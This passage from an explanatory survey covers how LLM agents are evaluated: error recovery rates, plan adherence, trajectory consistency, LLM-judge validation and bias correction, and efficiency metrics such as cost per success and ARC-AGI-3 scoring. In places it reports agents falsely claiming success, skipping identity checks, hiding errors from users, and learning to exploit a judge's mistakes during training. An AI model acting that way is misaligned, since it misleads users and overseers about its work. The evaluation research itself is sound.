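Agents often have good reason to change a plan midway. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* allows for this by grading agents against the latest version of their plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) also considers revised plans, but it counts any omitted step as a failure, even if the result is no worse. An adherence score does not show whether a revision was sensible. An evaluator can judge that by checking what new information prompted the change and whether the new plan still covers every requirement. For example, a refund agent that drops the policy check to save time has made its plan worse, even if it follows the new plan exactly.

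### How often agents recover from mistakes

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery by marking three points in a run. The *onset* of an error is the first step where it occurs. *Recognition* is the first step where the agent visibly acknowledges the error or tries to correct it, and *recovery* is the first step where the record shows that the problem is gone. In one example, an agent searching for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, then typed "SEA" into it. It noticed the problem at step 5, two steps after the onset, and recovered at step 8, five steps after the onset, by returning to the airline's site.

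Graders can measure recovery by the share of errors that an agent notices, the share it recovers from and the number of steps it needs. Duan and colleagues marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks, using two language models to propose labels and three people to check them. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%. On desktop tasks, the rate ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the longest took 78. The medians exclude errors that the agents never corrected.

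Partial recovery was not associated with a higher success rate. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Hard tasks probably make both recovery and success less likely, so these figures do not show how much recovery helps.

A small open model, Qwen3-8B, did much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that it recovered from 18.7% of its faulty steps on two tool-use benchmarks and corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that had any.

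Recovery rates like these do not allow a fair comparison between agents, because each agent makes its own mistakes and some are easier to fix. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) instead saved 129 moments just after an agent's error and had other models take over from there. One such error is switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, where the tool reports success and nothing looks wrong. Each model continued under four conditions: with no help, with a notice that an earlier action was wrong, with the location of the error, and with guidance on repairing it.

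Dokme and colleagues score error correction separately from complete recovery. For a complete recovery, the agent must correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. If there is a user, the agent must also follow the policy, achieve what the user wanted, make no false claims and tell the user about the error. The table shows results for four of the 12 models.

| Model | Corrected, no help | Complete recovery, no help | Corrected, with guidance | Complete recovery, with guidance |
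|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21% | 16% | 43% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 19% | 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 1% | 14% | 3% |

The two GPT models were not tested on AppWorld, the environment where complete recovery was rarest, so their lead over the others is somewhat exaggerated. Telling a model that there was an error, or where it was, made almost no difference for most models. Some errors were impossible to fix, and for many others the researchers knew of no fix. On the 37 errors outside AppWorld with a known fix, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with guidance.

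Outcome grading can miss the damage from uncorrected errors. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's tests left the original error in place, including cases of duplicate payment. Most agents also rarely told the user about the error. On telecom and banking tasks without repair guidance, GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 74% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%.

These rates are much lower than Duan and colleagues', probably because an agent that types into the wrong field can see the mistake on its next screen. *ParaRecover* (2026) also found that high success rates can hide poor recovery. The models it tested all had a pass@1 above 89%, but they averaged below 70 on its benchmark of finding and repairing errors.

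### Telling backtracking from repetition

An agent may return to an earlier step because it has learned something or because it is stuck. The *loop rate*, another measure in Lassiter and Bent's survey, is

1 − (number of different actions / total number of actions).

Suppose a coding agent edits a program in three different ways and runs the same test after each edit. Two of its six actions repeat an earlier one, so its loop rate is 33%. A research agent also has a loop rate of 33% if it opens a page, tries the same failed search three times, reads a result and stops. The loop rate doesn't distinguish the repeated tests, which each gave the coding agent new information, from the repeated searches, which gave the research agent none.

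An evaluator can separate such cases by checking whether anything relevant had changed since the agent last took the same action, and whether the new result brought the agent closer to its goal. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that has already determined which of two products fits the budget but keeps switching between their pages. Each switch is a valid action, but the agent makes no progress until it picks a product.

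Two benchmarks treat retries in nearly opposite ways. *LiveClawBench* (2026) counts a response to a failed call as good recovery only if the agent changes the call's arguments or switches to a different tool. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, can make tools fail at random, and they calculate

robustness = types of tool that failed but later worked for the agent / types of tool that failed.

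Ye and colleagues argue that repeating a broken call ten times shows persistence rather than robustness, but their formula gives full credit if the repeated call works. It often will, because faults in their test occur independently on each call. Full credit is fair when a server is briefly overloaded, and *LiveClawBench*'s measure would penalise a sensible retry in that case. *LiveClawBench*'s measure is more useful when the call itself is wrong, because repeating it is pointless.

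*LiveClawBench* also measures habits that affect whether an agent avoids errors or catches them early. These measures include the share of changes that the agent follows with a read or a test within three steps, and the share of edits it makes to files it has not read.

Faults made the agents in *Claw-Eval* less consistent but did not greatly reduce their best performance. As the fault rate rose from zero to 60%, Claude Opus 4.6's pass@3 fell by 3.7 points and its pass^3 by 14.3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 fell by 24.2 points.

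### Claw-Eval's three sources of evidence

An agent may claim to have done something that it did not do. For its 300 tasks, *Claw-Eval* therefore draws on three separate sources of evidence:

- the trajectory, which the testing software records outside the agent's environment
- audit logs, in which simulated services such as an email system record every request they receive
- a snapshot of the environment after the run, including the files the agent produced

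If an agent reports that it sent an email, the email system's log shows whether it did. The grading scripts and reference answers are added to the environment only after the agent stops, so it cannot read them.

The score for a run is

safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness).

The safety score multiplies the rest of the score, so an agent with a safety score of 0 scores 0 overall. The main results used no artificial faults, so every run got a robustness score of 1. A harmless agent that did nothing would therefore score 0.2.

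Ye and colleagues compared their system with a single LLM judge that was given the whole conversation, every tool call and the grader's source code, but not the audit logs or snapshots. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations and 15 of the 118 robustness problems that the full system found. They present this result as evidence against grading that ignores the trajectory, although the judge was given the conversation and tool calls.

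The full system caught those safety violations by searching the tool calls for specific text, which a program does more reliably than a language model. The comparison supports using code to check simple rules, but it does not measure what outcome checks miss. It also relies on the full system's findings being correct. Because there were only 27 violations, the judge's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 63%.

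Cao and colleagues tested outcome checks more directly by examining how agents treated the customer and followed the rules in runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. They found violations in 27% to 78% of these runs. Counting only successes without violations lowered the three models' pass^4 scores from 18–58% to 2–24% and changed their ranking.

The exact figures are uncertain because an LLM judge checked for violations and the researchers' manual review found contradictory grading in τ-bench itself. The violations also vary in seriousness, since the checks cover misstatements and unanswered questions as well as forbidden actions.

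### Whether an agent takes the same route each time

Rabanser and colleagues measure *trajectory consistency* by comparing every pair of runs at the same task. One measure compares the mix of actions. If p and q are the shares of each kind of action in two runs, and m is the average of p and q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ).

The divergence is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The consistency of the mix is 1 minus the average divergence.

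The other measure, sequence consistency, compares order. The distance between two sequences is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Sequence consistency is 1 minus the average of these distances.

| First run | Second run | Consistency of mix | Consistency of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, edit, test | Read, edit, test | 1 | 1 |
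| Read, edit, test | Read, test, edit | 1 | 0.33 |
| Read, edit, test | Read, edit, edit | 0.79 | 0.67 |

In the middle row, both runs contain each action once, so the mix of actions is identical. But turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of three steps, so the sequence consistency is one third.

In Rabanser and colleagues' tests on GAIA and τ-bench, the kinds of action agents took were much more consistent from run to run than the order of those actions. The researchers call this pattern "what but not when" and see it as a sign of limited planning. However, as defined, the consistency score for the mix of actions can never be lower than the score for their sequence, because any difference in the mix adds at least as much to the distance between the sequences, so only the size of the gap is informative. Some changes of order are also harmless, such as searching the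 web before opening an attached file instead of after.

### Whether to reward a particular route

Anthropic advises against checking that an agent took specific steps in a set order. It has found such tests too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate, and it says grading the result is often better. Requiring an exact match of steps would fail the refund run, for example, even though the customer got the right refund. But Anthropic's own illustrative refund test does check some steps, requiring the agent to verify the customer's identity, pay no more than $100 and send a confirmation, in no stated order.

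Safety is the strongest reason to grade an agent's full trajectory. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder, so no harm results, and a grader that checks only the final booking would pass the run. But anyone who guessed a booking reference could exploit the same shortcut.

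Anthropic's argument and the safety argument mostly apply to different steps. Few users mind how a coding agent searches for a bug, but an identity check is itself a requirement. Rules for specific steps can enforce such requirements and let the agent choose how to do the rest, which is close to what Anthropic's refund test does.

The argument from auditing goes further, because it favours agents that take similar routes each time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that varied routes make an agent's work harder to review and reverse. The order of steps can also matter, since a refund agent that pays first might be interrupted before it confirms that the goods have come back. These are good reasons to value consistency in a bank or an airline. The researchers accept that they apply less to creative work, and that an agent with several routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles. They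 also warn that training agents to be consistent may discourage the exploration that leads to new strategies.

Liu and colleagues argue that the steps an agent takes can show whether it reasoned its way to a repair or had memorised the benchmark. Their adherence score is weak evidence of this, since a model that remembered the fix could still go through all four phases, and a capable agent might reasonably skip reproducing an obvious bug. Testing agents on unfamiliar tasks is a more direct check. Adherence was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, but the Pro tasks were probably harder as well as less familiar, so the drop does not show how much the agents had relied on memory.

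## How far automated trajectory graders can be trusted

Researchers often use LLM judges to look for violations, errors and recoveries in trajectories, because people cannot read every trajectory. A judge's mistakes can change the reported rate of a behaviour or the ranking of agents, so evaluators need to measure how often the judge is wrong.

### Checking a grader against people

To start validating a grader, people label a sample of trajectories that were not used to write its instructions, without seeing its verdicts. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling passes and failures, every category of verdict, and runs the grader did not flag, since any cases it missed would otherwise stay hidden. One careful reader is enough to label a fact, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but judgements of harm or quality need several readers.

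For *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts each labelled the same 100 trajectories using exactly the information the judge had, so any disagreement reflected how they read the evidence. This design cannot show whether the judge had enough evidence.

The next step is to measure how often people agree with one another, which shows how clear the question is. Raw agreement looks high when one answer is very common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

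κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of personalised phone agents, an LLM judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. But only one person labelled each trajectory, so the study does not show how often two people would have agreed.

Evaluators can then calculate three measures of the grader's accuracy:

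- *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct
- *recall* or *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that it flags
- *specificity*, the share of clean cases that it leaves unflagged

Accuracy is a poor measure of a grader when the behaviour it should flag is rare. If 5% of runs contain a violation, a grader that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

Dubois and colleagues' grader for refusals had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.998. While reviewing the results, they noticed agents that gave up by claiming a task was unsolvable, so they widened the definition of refusal and reran the grader on the same sample. The second run was not an independent test, because the sample had shaped the definition. They advise revalidating a grader whenever its underlying model changes.

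### Measured accuracy on web, phone and desktop tasks

For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories of web agents. When two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. None of the 12 LLM judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the trajectories that each judge passed had failed.

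The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had higher precision, 83.8%, but identified only 55.9% of the successes. One rejected a correct answer because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just "Acadia National Park". On the WebArena benchmark, experts gave GPT-4o a higher success rate than Qwen2.5-VL (42.3% against 33.3%), but both the rule-based grader and a GPT-4o judge ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o.

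Newer judges are more accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 phone trajectories. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and was highest when Gemini 3 Flash was given a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots. That judge matched the final labels about as often as pairs of human annotators had agreed before discussing their differences (88.4%). Errors by less accurate judges moved agents by up to 13 places in a ranking of 24 results.

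In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more detailed grading. Annotators labelled every step of agents' work on 305 desktop tasks, each divided into subgoals. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same questions after reading each whole trajectory at once. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, as a percentage.

| Question about each step | Second human | GPT-5.6 Sol |
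|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge recognised finished work nearly as well as human annotators did, but it was much worse than they were at recognising infeasible subgoals. Annotators judged 15.3% of subgoals infeasible, while GPT-5.6 Sol judged 9.7% infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. The results cover only one family of models because Claude, Gemini and open models could not process such large requests.

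### Judging one step at a time

Locating an error is harder than deciding whether a run succeeded. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gave models the complete record of a run and asked for the type and location of every error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18.3% of the time on GAIA records and 5.0% on SWE-bench records. The GAIA records averaged nearly 300,000 tokens and the SWE-bench records more than 600,000. Three of the eight models could not process the SWE-bench set.

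Madvil and colleagues divided the same records into *spans*, single units of activity such as a model call or a tool call. GPT-5.4 graded each span separately, with neighbouring spans as context where needed. It scored model calls for following instructions and sound reasoning, and tool calls for whether they achieved their purpose. Other prompts graded the whole run, and a language model then translated the low scores into TRAIL's error types. The researchers compared this method with models that read the whole record at once and with AgentCompass, an earlier multi-stage system.

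| Method | GAIA: location | GAIA: location and type | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: location and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole record | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole record | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| AgentCompass | 65.7% | 23.9% | 25.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

GPT-5.4 located errors far more accurately when given short inputs than when given whole records, even though the whole-record scores exclude the 6% of GAIA records and 23% of SWE-bench records that were too long for it. But Madvil and colleagues define location accuracy as the share of flagged spans that contain a labelled error, which measures precision and doesn't show how many errors the method missed.

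TRAIL's labels also have faults. When a model called a tool with malformed arguments, annotators sometimes placed the error on the model call and sometimes on the tool call. Two of the error types, "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance", overlap so much that annotators applied both to the same mistake. A flawless grader could therefore score well below 100%.

### How false flags distort a rate

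Even an accurate grader can greatly overestimate how common a rare behaviour is. Suppose 5% of 10,000 trajectories contain a violation, and a grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No violation | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 9.25% of the trajectories, nearly twice the true rate, and 51% of its flags are false. Real graders can do much worse. In AgentRewardBench, about 93% of GPT-4o mini's flags for harmful side effects were false.

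Evaluators can correct the rate if they know how often the grader errs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two sources of flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for LLM judges:

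true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the evaluator had estimated it from 100 clean trajectories and the grader had left 95 of them unflagged, the 95% interval would run from about 89% to 98%. A specificity of 98% would imply a true rate of about 8%, and anything below 90.75% would give a negative rate, so that validation sample is too small to show that any violations occurred. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, accounts for this uncertainty by randomly redrawing the sensitivity, specificity and data thousands of times and recalculating the rate each time.

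The way evaluators choose the validation sample can also distort their estimate of the grader's sensitivity. If they read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged trajectories from the example, they would find about 49 violations in the first group and perhaps one in the second. Pooling the two groups would give a sensitivity estimate of 98% instead of 90%. To avoid this, they have to weight each group by its share of all the trajectories.

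The formula also fails when the grader's flags carry little information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the formula becomes unstable as sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1, because the denominator approaches zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an extreme case from a company's food-ordering agent. The automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The check therefore had a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, for which the formula gives 0/0.

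In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge in that system wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or in order confirmation. Its rubric had no category for them, so it filed 113 under "brand voice". The final check did not use the rubric and failed a conversation only for a crash or a broken fixed rule. Evaluators therefore need to validate the whole system's verdict as well as the judge's assessment of each conversation.

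### When a judge errs more on some agents than others

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* reanalyses AgentRewardBench and suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of trajectories but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Long runs may differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause. But when the correction for each agent was estimated from the other agents' trajectories, the corrected success rates ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low.

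Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote does not solve this. If the judge is usually wrong about some kind of trajectory, the majority will be wrong even more often.

Random human audits are a better remedy. A person checks a random sample of each agent's runs, and the evaluator adds the average difference (the human verdict minus the automated one) to the flagged rate. If a person checked 2,000 of the 10,000 trajectories above, they would find, on average, 95 false flags and 10 missed violations. The evaluator would then add (10 − 95) / 2,000, or −4.25 points, lowering the rate from 9.25% to 5%.

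Because the sample is random, this works on average however poor the judge is. But a poor judge may add no precision, and with so many false flags, the adjusted estimate in this example would be no more precise than the 2,000 human labels alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a version that gives the judge less weight to make the estimate more precise. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* reports a simulation of four agents in which a refined form of auditing kept the bias below 0.3 points, while one shared correction never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts.

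### What misleads a judge

Judges tend to accept agents' claims about their own work. In one AgentRewardBench run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that judges also accepted a final screen that looked right without checking the answer on it.

Missing context can make a judge look better than it is. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A small model that saw only the customer's request and that reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It saw exactly the same text for the original, correct runs, so it must have flagged those just as often.

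Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the correct originals from its rate on their faulty copies. The difference was zero for these faults. It rose to 0.69 when the judge saw every step, and to 1.00 when it was also instructed to check each one. Single faults in a scripted environment are probably easier to find than the mistakes agents make on their own.

Giving a grader more context does not always help. In AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o mini's precision was 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page and 62.1% when it also received a text description of the page's structure.

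Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour longer outputs and those of their own or similar models. Wang, Gu and colleagues found no favouritism towards related models on phone tasks. The Qwen judge graded failed runs by a Qwen agent more harshly, and GPT-5 mini graded its own family about the same as others. They could test only these two pairings, so evaluators should still check for favouritism when judge and agent are related.

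### Training against the grader

When developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards in training, the agent can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained copies of one phone agent with four different graders, then tested every copy with the AndroidWorld benchmark's official checker. The success rates are the best each copy reached during training.

| Grader used in training | Grader's accuracy | Agent's success rate |
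|---|---|---|
| Official checker | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 39.9% |

Agents trained with more accurate graders performed better, although the official checker had an advantage because the final test also used it. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate graders, but Qwen marked more failed runs as successful, which may explain why its agent did worse. The evidence for this is weak because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

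A judge may become less accurate when an agent is trained on its scores, because training favours any behaviour the judge scores highly, including behaviour it scores wrongly. Developers can detect this by keeping some human labels or a separate grader out of training, and by revalidating the judge on the trained agent's trajectories. If the judge's scores rise while the independent scores do not, the agent is probably learning to raise its score without doing the task better.

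### Whether judging the judge only moves the problem

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent grader, because finding a specific behaviour in a record is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This is their reply to the concern that using judges to make up for unreliable benchmarks only moves the problem, since the judges need checking too.

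The evidence supports trusting automated graders when the question is precise and the trajectory contains the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol could tell almost as well as a person whether a step completed a subgoal, and Mohammadi's small model found every inserted fault of the four types once it had the steps and clear instructions. The case for trusting graders is weaker for questions such as whether a subgoal was feasible, because the grader has to work out what else the agent could have tried, which is close to doing the task.

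In practice, researchers ultimately check automated graders against human labels, but people also make mistakes. In both AgentRewardBench and the phone study, pairs of annotators disagreed about success in roughly 11% of cases, so some of a grader's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

Evaluators can also use a judge to choose which trajectories people should read. In the example of 10,000 trajectories, someone who read only the 925 flagged ones would find 450 of the 500 violations. To estimate how many violations the judge had missed, they would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged trajectories.

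## Measuring efficiency: steps, tokens, time and money

Software can count an agent's actions and tokens, time the run and add up its cost, so these measurements don't require a judge. It is harder to choose which measure to use, because they often give conflicting results, and to decide how to treat failed runs.

### Four counts that can disagree

An action, or step, is one move in the environment, such as a command or a click. Action counts are unaffected by price changes, but one action can be a single keystroke or a 200-line script. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes a test of coding agents on programs that researchers had rewritten without changing their behavior. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Opus, running in the scaffold mini-SWE-agent, took nearly 20% fewer steps with the rewritten programs than with the originals.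 But it wrote about twice as many tokens per step, and the total cost rose by about 4%.

Most of the tokens in a run are input, because the model usually receives the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the input totals 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the input. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) confirms that input tokens drive the cost of coding agents. Providers often charge less for text they have stored from an earlier step, so two runs with equal token counts can cost different amounts. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) therefore recommends reporting new input, stored input and generated tokens separately, alongside the amount billed.

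Users care most directly about cost, but it depends on the provider's prices as well as the agent's behaviour. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Elapsed time matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but it is hard to measure fairly. Kapoor and colleagues did not report it for HAL, their agent leaderboard, because they ran many tests in parallel and providers' rate limits could have slowed the agents.

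### Cost per success

The average cost of a run flatters agents that fail cheaply. An agent that gives up after two steps uses few tokens, and *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* warns against counting such early failures as savings. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, include the failures by calculating

cost per success = average cost of a run / success probability.

If runs are independent, an agent with success probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to get its first success. An agent that costs $2 per run and succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts, or $2.50. One that costs $1 per run and succeeds 25% of the time needs four attempts, or $4, which is 60% more per success.

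The formula assumes that the user can recognise a success at no cost. If checking each attempt takes $3 worth of someone's time, the two figures become $6.25 and $16, so expensive checking favours the more reliable agent.

Dividing a benchmark's total cost by its number of successes can also mislead. Suppose the hypothetical agents A and B each cost $1 per run on a ten-task benchmark and succeed half the time, so both cost $2 per success overall. A finishes five of the tasks for $1 each but can't finish the others however many times it runs, while B can finish any of the ten for $2 on average.

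Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost for each problem separately. The cost is infinite for a problem that a model never solves, so they let a human expert take over wherever the expert would be cheaper. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and an expert available, adding two-digit numbers cost about $0.00005 per problem, roughly 400 times less than with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. But on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, the average cost was $15.33 with Llama and $2.85 with o1, because Llama left far more of the work to the expert. These models are now old, but the example shows why a cheaper model can cost more to use on hard problems.

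### Success weighted by path length

Researchers who study robot navigation faced a similar problem, since a robot that wanders through every room before it finds the kitchen has technically succeeded. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed *success weighted by path length* (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

N is the number of attempts. For attempt i, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A success in 25 steps when 10 would have been enough scores 10/25, or 0.4. A failure scores 0 however short the path.

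SPL combines success rate and path efficiency in one number. A robot that always succeeds but takes a path twice as long as the shortest one scores 0.5, and so does a robot that takes the shortest path half the time and fails otherwise. Anderson and colleagues recommend SPL as the main measure but encourage researchers to report others too, including the distribution of path lengths and the time and energy used.

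Later work identified further weaknesses in SPL. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path is not always the fastest, since a robot may have to slow down for tight turns, and that SPL does not penalise pausing. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that SPL is stricter on short paths. Two wasted steps reduce the score to 0.67 on a four-step path but only to 0.95 on a 40-step path, so scores are not comparable between task sets with different path lengths.

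SPL also requires the evaluator to know the shortest path. Nobody knows the fewest commands needed to repair a large program, so evaluators who want a similar score for other kinds of agent need a different reference.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores action efficiency

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, uses human players as its reference. It has 135 small games, each played on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal as they play. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two main reasons for counting actions: doing so allows a direct comparison with people, and it penalises an agent that tries everything.

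ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the current rules. For each level that the agent completes,

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the agent took)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed that level. If an even number completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts.

The game score is a weighted average in which each level's weight is its level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that fails the last of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final result is the average of all game scores. The table shows the calculation for an invented game.

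| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 |

The weighted total is 7.9 out of 15, so the agent scores 52.7%.

Squaring the ratio penalizes extra actions much more heavily than SPL does. An agent that takes 25 actions against a baseline of 10 scores 0.16 instead of 0.4. ARC Prize chose the square because it considered half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person.

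The original baseline was the second-best player's action count on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one game an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, so such a strict baseline partly measured luck. ARC Prize switched to the median in April 2026. It also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, so that high scores on some levels can offset a low score on another.

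A score of 100% is well above what an average person achieves, because the baseline leaves out players who never finished the level. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of their 342 attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July 2026, OpenAI traced part of its models' poor results to the scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

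ARC Prize now uses two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter uses memory features the model's developer built. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives Astra's score and total cost at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are in the table.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
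|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Provider Adapter, the total cost fell each time effort increased, perhaps because better reasoning saved enough moves to offset its own cost. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so chance may explain small differences in score.

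At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It was much less efficient with money. The 99.9% result cost about $342 for each of the 55 games in the test set. Human participants earned about $12.78 per game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. If they finished 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, their cost per success was about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's.

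By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Some other recent models scored far lower, including Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. The benchmark can no longer show much difference in efficiency between the leaders, because a model that needs half as many actions as the baseline on every level gets the same 100% as one that matches it.

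### Accuracy and cost on nine benchmarks

Kapoor and colleagues compared accuracy with cost on a wider range of work. For HAL, they collected 21,730 runs by agents using nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web use, science and customer service, for a total of about $40,000. They plotted accuracy against cost rather than combining them into one score, and marked the *Pareto frontier*, the line showing the best accuracy available at each cost. The line includes mixtures of agents, since a user could send a random 30% of tasks to one agent and the rest to another.

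The most expensive agent was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it in seven. Gemini 2.0 Flash was hard to beat at its price, but it wasn't necessarily accurate. The scaffold also made a large difference. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points.

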